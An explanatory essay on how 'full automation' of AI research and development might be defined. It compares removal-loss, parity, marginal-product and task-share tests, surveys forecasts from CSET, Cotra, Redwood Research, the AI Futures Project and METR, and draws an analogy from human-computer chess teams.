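# What would count as full automation of AI research and development

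## What AI research consists of and why the last step of automating it matters

AI research, short for AI research and development, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly and includes data collection, new training methods and better hardware, although people dispute the field's boundaries. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. AI systems now do a large part of it at the companies that build them, and some people at those companies expect AI to do all of it within a few years. This point is usually called full automation, but people who use the term disagree about what would count as reaching it.

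### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts over billions or trillions of examples to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into stages. Staff first collect, clean and filter the data. In pre-training, the model then learns general patterns from text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. This stage needs less computing power but a lot of human labour, though artificial training data has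 begun to reduce that labour. Developers then integrate the model with other software, release it, and keep correcting it while it is in use.

Research determines what to produce, and it runs in a loop. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mixture of training text would make a model better at mathematics. The researcher writes the code, trains one small model on the new mixture and another on the old, and compares them. If the difference looks real, larger trials follow, because an idea can work in a small model and fail in a big one. The company puts the change into the large training run for its next model only after those trials.

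Each round of the loop needs a way to tell better models from worse ones. One common measure is pre-training loss, which shows how well a model compresses text before any post-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* because it lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Other evaluations give the model tasks in coding, science or safety, but good scores on them often overstate how useful the model will be in practice. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of its own use of AI, lists several stages of the loop, including designing improvements, writing evaluations, building infrastructure for testing at scale, finding bugs and final integration. Any one of these can hold up the rest. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large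 training runs in *An Alien Mind* as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who launched them.

Toner and colleagues divide the human part of this work between two job titles, though the roles overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments to keep them from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets.

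The other main ingredient is computing power, or compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% paid for the final training runs of models it released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, artificial data and unreleased models. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, but the companies differ a good deal in size and business model, and final training runs took a minority of the spending at all three.

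Compute also costs more than people do. According to figures Epoch AI took from MiniMax's stock-market filings, the company spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent about two and a half times as much on research compute as on staff. Spending at the frontier is far larger and growing fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A scientist who picks the next experiment is therefore deciding how to spend a budget that can be much larger than the payroll. This is one reason the choice may matter more than the few hours it takes would suggest, and why it will keep causing difficulty in definitions of full automation.

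### Tasks, jobs and organisations

Most current automation depends on agents. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, plus software that lets the model plan, act, look at the result and try again. For example, a chatbot answers a question about a bug, while an agent can open the code, change it, run the tests and repeat until they pass.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case in which a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days it would normally take.

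Claude automated a task in that case. Economists who study automation usually break each occupation into tasks and ask which ones a machine can do. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) applies this method to AI companies and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

A job consists of tasks and the responsibility for deciding which of them need doing. The engineer in the example still had a job after Claude found the fault, because somebody had to notice that the crashes mattered, hand the problem over and accept the fix. Automating nine tasks out of ten may change the job without eliminating it. It may even add to the job, since some participants at the CSET workshop expected researchers to keep discovering new kinds of contribution that AI could not yet make.

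Automating an organisation's output is different from automating its jobs. An AI company exists to produce and sell better models, and it could in principle do so without reproducing every job that people once held there. For example, human researchers write memos to tell each other what they found, but Epoch AI observes that AI systems might have other ways of passing on results, in which case nobody would need to automate memo-writing. A company could also automate every research job and still depend on people to raise money, buy hardware and keep the data centres running. The number of automated tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether the organisation could run without people.

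### Why the last step attracts attention

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of the idea that machines might take over their own design. I. J. Good, a statistician and early computer scientist, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

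Good also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reprints beside the argument. The date was wrong, but that does not affect his argument, and the breadth of his definition matters more. Good's machine beats people at everything, so he did not have to ask which parts of research it could do. That question does need an answer for present systems, which are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others.

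Even a small share of human work can limit how much AI speeds up research. If people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole takes a tenth as long as before, so progress can be at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it: as Claude produced more code, human review became the new bottleneck. Once no step waits for a person, this limit disappears and the pace depends largely on the supply of compute.

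Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which automating AI research could raise the risks of AI. First, people would understand and control the research less, because AI systems would produce more of it in forms that people find hard to read, while competition would leave less time for review. Second, if progress accelerated, researchers, officials and the public would have less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. Each problem would make the other worse. Automation could also help make AI safer, which is one of the reasons OpenAI gives for pursuing it. A system that can do AI research could also do safety research, and so help find better ways of keeping AI systems to human intentions.

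It is unclear how much of this depends on the very last step, despite the attention that step receives. Some participants in the CSET workshop expected automation to accelerate itself, while others expected it to level off, either because some tasks would be hard to automate or because each improvement in AI would lead to too little further improvement. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, since AI that only assists researchers already speeds them up. Human understanding is also lost gradually, as people stop reading more and more of the work. The last step seems special because, after it, the work could continue without anyone who understands what is going on, even if people are still involved.

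### Three uses of the phrase

Toner and colleagues take full automation to mean that "the entire AI R&D process is being driven by AI systems". They include the design and manufacture of hardware in that process, insofar as this improves AI. Taken literally, this definition would not be met by a company whose AI systems invented and trained every new model if people still designed the chips.

OpenAI aims to build a system that does a researcher's work. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had the intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.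 The automated researcher would set its own research questions and need less human input, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI describes this system too as working under human supervision, so the company could fully meet its 2028 target with people still in charge of the research.

Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This definition concerns what a system could do, given enough compute. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), who co-wrote the Anthropic piece, puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark also explains this phrase in terms of ability, as a system that could plausibly build its own successor, although the phrase itself sounds stricter.

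The differences would show if a company had such a system but chose to keep people involved in every important decision. Anthropic's condition would be met, because the ability exists. OpenAI's target would probably be met too, but it would be debatable whether AI was "driving" the entire process, as CSET's phrase requires.

### Where things stand in December 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. People still set priorities and judge results. OpenAI's staff choose the research priorities, pick which ideas and findings to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still falls far short of them in choosing goals. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, and outsiders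 have trouble checking it. When the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and where the compute goes. The companies also see reasons to keep people involved. Kaplan wrote on 4 December that, while so much about AI's alignment with human intentions is uncertain, recursive self-improvement without human oversight is something "we must avoid".

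### What a definition has to settle

Saying when AI research is fully automated requires a series of choices, most of which can change the date.

- What is the test? One approach imagines that all the people stop work, or that all the AI does, and asks how much progress would be left.
- Is it enough that one more human researcher would add nothing?
- How many leftover tasks can there be, given that AI may fail at rare ones that look no harder than the rest?
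- How reliable must the systems be before nobody checks their work?
- Does carrying out the research suffice, or must AI also choose what to research?
- Where does the work end? It might stop at the trained model, or take in chips, electricity and money.
- Does a process count as automated if people still maintain it from outside, as they do for factories that run with nobody on the floor?
- What about people who stay because a company or a law wants them there, when AI could do their part?
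- Under what conditions must AI manage alone? The engineers who drew up levels of driving automation had to answer this for cars.
- What could anyone measure to find out what human researchers still add?
- Is there a sharp threshold at all, or only a long decline in how much people contribute?

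## Tests that imagine the humans, or the AI, taken away

Suppose that every researcher and engineer at an AI company stopped work tomorrow and the AI systems carried on without them. The share of progress that the company would lose is the removal loss. Write Y(H, A) for the output of a research effort with humans H and AI systems A. The AI systems alone would produce Y(0, A), so

removal loss = 1 − Y(0, A) / Y(H, A).

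A company that makes 100 units of progress a year with its staff, and would make 60 without them, has a removal loss of 40%. The loss would be 100% if the AI systems could make no progress alone, and 0% if removing the staff made no difference.

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR defines full automation by imagining that the leading AI company fires all its technical staff. AI research is fully automated if the company's technical progress on the relevant benchmarks would then slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the number "pretty arbitrary" and notes that a different one would make the milestone more or less extreme. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay on software engineering from the AI safety group Redwood Research, sets the threshold at a slowdown of about 5%. A company whose progress would slow by 15% would therefore have fully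 automated its research by Cotra's threshold but not by Redwood's.

People could also still be in charge even if removing them would reduce progress only a little. Cotra had already used the 25% test in January 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter. She expected that research at that point would feel like people giving broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, to teams of thousands of AI agents that then ran dozens of experiments by themselves. Those people would still choose the direction, even though firing them would reduce progress by less than a quarter.

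Cotra argues that removal loss is still 100% in every major sector of the economy, and always has been. If nobody could do farm work, ploughs and combine harvesters would stand idle and people would starve, just as their ancestors would have. This is only true over a long enough period, since an unattended solar farm would keep producing electricity until enough of its equipment had failed. With that qualification the claim seems right, so even a removal loss of 99% in AI research would be new.

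### Adequacy and parity

Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which removal loss drops below 100%, when the AI systems can make some progress alone, however slow and wasteful. In January she thought that progress would basically stop if AI had to do everything. In April she still thought so, but with less confidence. Agents could already run for a long time, give instructions to other agents and leave notes for them, so perhaps tens of thousands of them, writing a lot of terrible code, would eventually advance the frontier a little. Adequacy would be hard to notice, according to the April post on Planned Obsolescence, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it.

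The next milestone needs a second removal. Take the AI away and keep the people, and the loss is 1 − Y(H, 0) / Y(H, A). Parity is the first point at which losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the humans. Both losses have the same denominator, so the condition reduces to

Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0).

In words, the AI systems alone would get more done than the people alone.

The two losses usually don't add up to 100%, so they can't be read as shares of the credit. On Cotra's farm, removing the people cuts output by 100%, and removing the machines would probably cut it by well over 90%, so the total is close to 200%. People and machines are complements there, meaning that each needs the other to be useful. The losses add up to exactly 100% only when the two solo outputs add up to the joint output, as with two teams that neither help nor hinder each other. The total falls below 100%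 when each side can do most of the other's work. For example, if the AI alone would make 90 units of progress, the people alone 80, and both together 100, the losses are 10% and 20%.

This is why AI can reach parity while people are still very valuable. The uplift, U, is how many times faster the work goes with AI than without it, or Y(H, A) / Y(H, 0). When the AI alone first matches the people alone, removal loss equals 1 − 1/U. If AI doubles the pace of research, removing the people at parity cuts progress by half, and if AI makes research ten times faster, removing them cuts it by 90%. Cotra describes her 25% definition as somewhat beyond parity, but the distance depends on the uplift. The loss at parity is under 25% only if U is below 4/3, and the more people and AI gain from working together, the further apart the two milestones are.

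### What the test leaves open

Cotra says many parts of the definition could be more precise. Four details matter most, and each can change whether a given company meets the definition.

The tests differ first in whom they remove. Cotra's wording removes the technical staff of one company, while Redwood Research's removes everyone who knows how to program or has done machine-learning research. A company whose executives are former engineers could pass Cotra's test under the first rule and fail it under the second. With only the technical staff gone, the executives might direct the agents and keep progress at 80% of its old pace, but if the executives were removed too, it might fall to 40%. Removing one company's staff also leaves every other company's researchers at work, and the AI systems could keep copying what those researchers publish. To find out whether AI could sustain progress across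 the whole field, the test would have to remove them as well.

The result also depends on whether the company spends the researchers' wages on more compute for the AI. At MiniMax, where staff cost about a third as much as research compute, the saved wages could pay for roughly a third more compute. Suppose the AI alone would reach 70% of the old pace with the existing chips, and 77% with the extra ones. The loss is 30% if the savings go to shareholders and 23% if they go to compute, and Cotra's threshold falls between the two. The time allowed for reorganising matters too. Companies arrange their code, meetings and approvals around people, and agents that inherit all this overnight may do much worse than agents with a few months to rebuild it. Redwood Research allows a brief period of adaptation in a related test for manufacturing and war, on condition that the AI does not improve in the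 meantime. Without that condition, a test with a long enough adaptation period would become a forecast about later AIs.

Duration matters even if the rules on money are clear. Over a period T, the natural measure is

loss over T = 1 − (progress without people during T) / (progress with people during T).

If the agents achieve nothing for three months while they reorganise and then run at 90% of the old pace, the loss is 100% after three months, about 33% after a year and 21% after two years. The company would fail the test at the first two dates and pass at the third. A short test can also make the agents look better than they are. Training runs that people launched earlier may carry on for a month, with agents restarting them when they crash, and then nobody has a good idea for the next one. That company would lose nothing in the first four weeks and 92% over the year. Cotra expected the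 agents of early 2026 to get stuck within weeks, so a test of a few days could have missed the failure. A two-year test is more informative than a one-week test, but it is also long enough for the AI to change greatly.

The last choice is the measure of progress. Cotra uses benchmarks, which suit AI systems well because most benchmark tasks are easy to score. Redwood Research found that agents do far better on software tasks they can check easily, because they can write tests and revise their work until it passes, so one bad decision rarely ruins the result. Its essay estimated that when such tasks need few new ideas, AI systems succeed half the time on those that would take a skilled human between a month and several years. It put this time horizon at about 20 times the figure for METR's standard tasks. Agents were much worse at research that needs judgement about which ideas to try. AI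 working alone might keep benchmark scores rising at a good pace while producing hardly any new methods, so its removal loss would look small if measured by benchmark scores and large if measured by new methods.

Even with one agreed measure, the choice of scale can decide whether AI R&D counts as fully automated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that AI software was becoming five times as efficient each year at the start of 2026. Suppose that AI working without humans would make it only 3.5 times as efficient each year. The loss from removing the humans is then 22% on a logarithmic scale, which suits growth that compounds. The loss is 38% if progress is measured as the gain over the starting level, which falls from 4 to 2.5 times that level. Only the 22% loss counts as full automation.

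### Preferring the AI to the people

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, frames its milestones as choices a company would make. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The exact test, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is whether a project with only AI coders would go as fast as one with only human coders, while using no more than 5% of its compute to run the AI coders.

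This is parity for one kind of work. In the test, the company has to give up either its engineers or its AI, a choice no real company faces. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will be making coding 20 times as fast when the Automated Coder arrives. If that figure and the test refer to the same output, removal loss is then 1 − 1/20, or 95%. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but losing the engineers would still cut its coding output to a twentieth. The engineers might spend their days on the few problems where the agents get stuck, and each of those problems could be holding up a lot of finished work.

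The limit on compute matters too, because the company's preference depends on how much compute the AI uses as well as what it can do. An AI that could do everything the engineers do but needed half the company's chips would leave far fewer for experiments, so the company might keep its engineers.

The group's second milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, compares the AI with more skilled people than the first does. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI has to match those people at research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the 2025 model, the AI can use 1% of the company's compute for this, and it must also qualify as an Automated Coder. An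 earlier version of the milestone was much harder to reach, because the AI had to equal a project's best researchers sped up 30 times and 30 times as numerous. Since the definition changed but the name didn't, forecasts of the milestone from different years are not directly comparable.

The AI Futures Project also wrote in 2025 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would make all human researchers obsolete, but its test does not establish that. AI alone could beat the world's best researchers working without AI and still do worse than those same researchers working with AI. A separate test would have to measure what, if anything, an extra person still adds, which economists call the person's marginal product.

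A company can also set a threshold that doesn't involve removing the people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the highest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly accounts for the change. Cotra reads METR's November report on Anthropic as evidence that the company has already met this threshold. If AI accounts for the whole doubling, taking the AI away would cut progress by about half. Y(0, A) could still be zero, so a company could meet Anthropic's threshold without having reached adequacy.

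### How far the definition moves the forecast

Cotra says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time until their median forecast, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The table lists the main tests. In it, H* is a team of the world's best researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

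| Milestone | Condition | Forecast, with its date |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Y(0, A) > 0 | Planned Obsolescence, April 2026: within a couple of years |
| Parity | Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0) | Redwood Research, spring 2026: median early 2031; Cotra's median early 2030 |
| Full automation, 25% version | Y(0, A) > 0.75 × Y(H, A) | Planned Obsolescence, January 2026: 10% chance by the end of 2026 |
| Full automation, 5% version | Y(0, A) ≈ 0.95 × Y(H, A) or more | Redwood Research, spring 2026: 26% chance by the end of 2028 |
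| Automated Coder | Y(0, A) ≥ Y(H, 0), for coding | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026: medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Y(0, A) ≥ Y(H*, 0) | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: likely in 2027 |
| 99% of tasks | f > 0.99 | METR, February 2026: median in 2032 |

Cotra's estimates fit her claim. In April she expected adequacy in about two years and parity about two years after that, so the wait for parity is twice as long. She expected supremacy, the point at which removing people would raise output, within another year. The gap is larger in a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, which makes the wait from 2023 nearly four times as long for full automation. Machines that were better at every task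 could presumably do every job, so some of the apparent sensitivity to definitions may be carelessness about wording.

By contrast, Redwood Research's essay gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and a 26% chance of full automation at the 5% level, only four points lower, though the two tests can have very different requirements. Both numbers make sense only if AI gets from parity to full automation quickly in most of the futures where it reaches parity by 2028. How much the definition matters therefore depends on how fast a forecaster expects AI to improve around that time. A forecaster who expects the two milestones to be years apart, rather than months, has to say which one is meant.

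The gaps between medians in the table also overstate the time between milestones. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up over several steps, which pushes the medians for later milestones further out. Redwood Research's medians for parity and for AI that beats top experts in every domain are about three and a half years apart, but its median for the time between the two is about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035.

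Comparing forecasts by different people is harder still. Clark's figure of at least 60% for the end of 2028 is more than twice Redwood Research's 26% for the same date. Some of that difference comes from different definitions and some from different expectations about AI, but readers can't tell from the two numbers alone how much comes from each.

METR's forecast uses the share of tasks that AI can do. In its model, research output is

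R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ are constants that set how much each one helps. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so their labour goes further as f rises. The model's median date for f above 99% is in 2032, and by 2035 it has research output 300 to 3,000 times higher. But f never reaches 100%, because METR ruled that out as a deliberately cautious assumption, and no task can stand in for another. Set L to zero and R is zero, however close f is to 1. The simulated company has automated more than 99% of its research and produces thousands of times as much as before, yet its removal loss is still 100% and it has not even reached adequacy. The assumption may well be wrong, but someone who accepts it will get a date from one definition and "never" from the other.

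New evidence has moved forecasts about as much as definitions have. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August their medians were November 2027 and January 2030. In the group's November update, every author forecast that even the Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Because that system must also be an Automated Coder, Lifland's date for the easier milestone had in effect moved at least two years earlier in three months. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

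METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest single reason. The group calculated from it that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of that for November had been less than 4%. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, points out that a published curve supports the finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster, but that far less public evidence supports the share of the speed-up that METR credits to AI. The forecast does not depend entirely on that share, because extrapolating the recent pace, with no further acceleration from automation, also puts the Superhuman AI Researcher before the end of 2027. Even with the same definition, the group's other methods give dates more than a year apart, from February 2027 (its full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure) to mid-2028 (a projection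 from employees' own reports of how much AI helps them).

### Running part of the test

No leading company will fire all its researchers to run this test in full, because its rivals would overtake it during the experiment. A definition that no one can check seems a poor basis for a forecast, let alone a law. But a company could run a smaller version of the test by taking people off one project, which would set it back much less.

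Redwood Research's essay describes something close to this, using models from early 2026. The author gave agents two software projects that would each take 3 to 30 person-years, along with guidance that took an hour or two to write. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was poor. On a research task, improving something that experts had already heavily optimised, they made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing which ones to spend time on, and they mostly made small adjustments.

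These runs are good evidence that AI alone could produce something in early 2026, at least once a person had picked the goal and the way to measure success. They don't measure a removal loss, because the author sometimes reminded the agents of their priorities or told them to keep going, and no team of people with AI did the same projects for comparison. A company could fill both gaps by randomly assigning half of twenty similar projects to agents alone and half to agents with their usual researchers, then comparing the results after three months. The company would lose only what the agents working alone failed to produce.

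The result would probably understate the loss from removing everyone. Agents on an unstaffed project still use tools that people elsewhere in the company maintain, and they build on those people's recent ideas. If the whole staff left, the agents would lose that maintenance and get no new ideas from people. A company could get closer to the full test by giving an entire research division a month off, though its people would still have chosen the projects before they left.

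The company could also vary how much human time a project gets. The Redwood Research author expected large returns from a person spending 15 minutes on advice occasionally, perhaps once a day, because agents often made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project. Running similar projects with a full team, with 15 minutes a day and with nobody would show how much of the loss comes from cutting the team's time to 15 minutes and how much from cutting those last 15 minutes. If 15 minutes a day prevented most of the loss, the company would still have a high removal loss but would need very little human labour to avoid most of it.

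## When humans add nothing at the margin

If 15 minutes of advice a day prevented most of a project's loss, those minutes would be worth far more than their share of the working hours suggests. They would have a high marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input while everything else stays the same. This differs from removal loss, which measures what all the people at a company contribute together. Saying that humans add nothing is therefore usually a stronger claim than saying that a company could do without them.

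### A company that could lose its people and still want more of them

Suppose that output depends on human work H and AI work A in this way:

Y = (√H + √A)².

With H = 1 and A = 100, output is (1 + 10)² = 121. Without the people, the AI produces 100. The removal loss is 21/121, or about 17%, so this company has fully automated its research under Cotra's 25% definition. The marginal products are

∂Y/∂H = 1 + √(A/H) = 11 and ∂Y/∂A = 1 + √(H/A) = 1.1.

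A small amount of extra human work is worth ten times as much as the same amount of extra AI work, so the company still has good reason to recruit researchers even though it passes the removal test.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the AI work grows to 10,000 while the human work stays at 1, output rises to 10,201 and the removal loss falls from 17% to 2%. But the marginal product of human work rises from 11 to 101, because each hour improves the work of many more agents.

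The calculation so far ignores the output lost to coordinating with people. People need meetings and explanations, and agents sit idle while people read. Suppose this coordination reduces output by 11 units for each unit of human work. With H = 1, net output is 121 − 11 = 110. A little more human work would add 11 units of output per unit of work but lose the same amount to coordination, so the marginal human adds nothing. But removing all the people would still reduce net output from 110 to 100, a loss of 9%.

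Any well-staffed firm keeps hiring until one more person would add nothing after costs, whether or not it uses AI. A laboratory with the right number of researchers in 2010 would have met this condition, although AI did none of its research. A useful criterion for full automation has to require that even the first human would add nothing, so that a company with no people could not gain by bringing some in.

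No coordination cost is high enough to make the company's best number of people zero, because the first tiny amount of human work has an almost unlimited return in the example's formula. The best number is H = A/(c − 1)², where A is the amount of AI and c is the coordination cost per unit of people, which is greater than 1. This number rises with the amount of AI. With c = 11 and 10,000 units of AI, the company does best with 100 units of people, and it would lose 9% by removing them.

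### Supremacy and overstaffing

At supremacy, removing the humans would raise output because, as Planned Obsolescence explains, people would no longer be worth the overhead of dealing with them or the food that keeps them alive. The definition has to count that overhead and food, because if people required neither and the AI could ignore them whenever they were wrong, having them around could never reduce output.

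An overstaffed company could meet Cotra's wording too early. If the company in the example had nine units of people instead of one, its gross output would be (3 + 10)² = 169, and coordination would take 99 of that, leaving 70. Removing everyone would raise net output to 100, so the company would seem to have reached supremacy. But cutting the staff to one unit would raise it to 110, so the company would still produce more with some people than with none.

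Write N(H, A) for output after subtracting the costs of having people. A version of supremacy that overstaffing can't trigger is

N(H, A) ≤ N(0, A) for every possible H.

The test must cover "every possible H" because one person might be useless where a team of ten would help, and testing only the first human would miss this. The company must also use its people as well as it can, since bad management could make good researchers look worthless.

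### When AI cannot work without people

Two inputs are substitutes if one can do the other's work. If people and AI are complements instead, like the people and machines on Cotra's farm, the removal test gives a very different result. Take

Y = HA / (H + A).

With H = 1 and A = 100, output is about 0.99. Output never rises above H, so extra AI soon adds almost nothing. Without the people, output is zero even with a billion units of AI, so no quantity of AI passes the removal test.

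The table compares this case with the earlier example and with simple addition. All three use one unit of human work and 100 units of AI work, and exclude coordination costs.

| How the inputs combine | Output | Removal loss | Marginal product of people | Marginal product of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H + A | 101 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| (√H + √A)² | 121 | 17% | 11 | 1.1 |
| HA / (H + A) | 0.99 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

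All three rows are cases of Y = (H^θ + A^θ)^(1/θ), with θ equal to 1, ½ and −1. AI alone produces something when θ is above zero and nothing when it is below zero. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses a function of this kind for research and assumes that θ is below zero, which might seem to rule out full automation for good.

The inputs in Jones's function are tasks, and a machine can take over a task that people used to do. Suppose the formula HA / (H + A) gives the output of two tasks that are both necessary, where H is the work done by people and A is the work done by AI. If the AI learns to do the people's task equally well, 100 units of AI split evenly between the tasks produce 50 × 50 / 100 = 25 without any people. With one unit of human work added and the AI divided to keep the tasks balanced, output is 25.25. Removing the people now reduces output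 by about 1% instead of 100%, and a unit of human work is worth exactly as much as a unit of AI work. Adding more of the old AI could never have done this, because it couldn't do the people's task. If people and AI are said to be complements in research, the reason may be the nature of the research or only what current AI can't do.

### Human and computer teams in chess

Chess has the clearest record of people becoming less useful to machines that could already beat them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. A year later Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. It grew into freestyle chess, where a team could use any people and programs. Players called a team of humans and computers a centaur.

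Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first big freestyle chess event in June 2005 with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they beat a team led by a grandmaster 2.5–1.5 in the final and finished ahead of Hydra, a giant chess machine. Neither was a strong player. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they credited their success to prepared openings and to knowing how each chess engine judged certain kinds of position. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, split them up, and compared different engines' evaluations. In the decisive game, they rejected the move that nearly every engine rated best. They thought Black's only sensible plan was to advance the central pawns, and the move they played meant that Black would have to displace the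 queen to do it.

How much such teams gained over engines alone is less certain. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances from the eight events of this series, held between 2005 and 2008, and about as many by computers. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choice of move most often, but the teams' average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

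By 2014, centaurs (humans playing chess with engines) had only a small advantage over engines alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports on a tournament with 30 entrants after 18 of its 29 rounds. Centaurs led pure engines 53.5–42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses, a lead of about one point per ten games. Twenty of the 24 wins came with the white pieces, which centaurs had slightly more often than their opponents. Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought centaurs gained mainly by exploiting White's opening advantage. One private engine on powerful hardware scored evenly against them.

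Nickel also listed the disadvantages of involving people. Operating the engines took time, and people made slips and misread the engines' output. An engine on its own could calculate without interruption, even throughout its opponent's turn. These are the coordination costs of the worked example, and they mattered more as the engines left less for people to improve. After a $20,000 tournament in 2017, the freestyle player Ozymandias wrote in the computer chess forum thread *$20,000 ICUC* that a centaur still seemed to play better than an engine, but by so little that the choice had become one of style. Another contributor warned that with so many draws, a mouse slip or a lost connection could decide the standings.

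Players in correspondence chess have days for each move, which gave people the best chance of finding something the engines had missed. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, which began in 2020, with two wins and 14 draws, and needed a tiebreak to finish ahead of three others. Of the 136 games in that final, 17 had a winner, and one player lost 13 of those. The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all of the wins because a former champion had died during the event. Ten players shared the title. The organisers could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the next final, so it started with 15. According to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025), about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments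 now end in draws.

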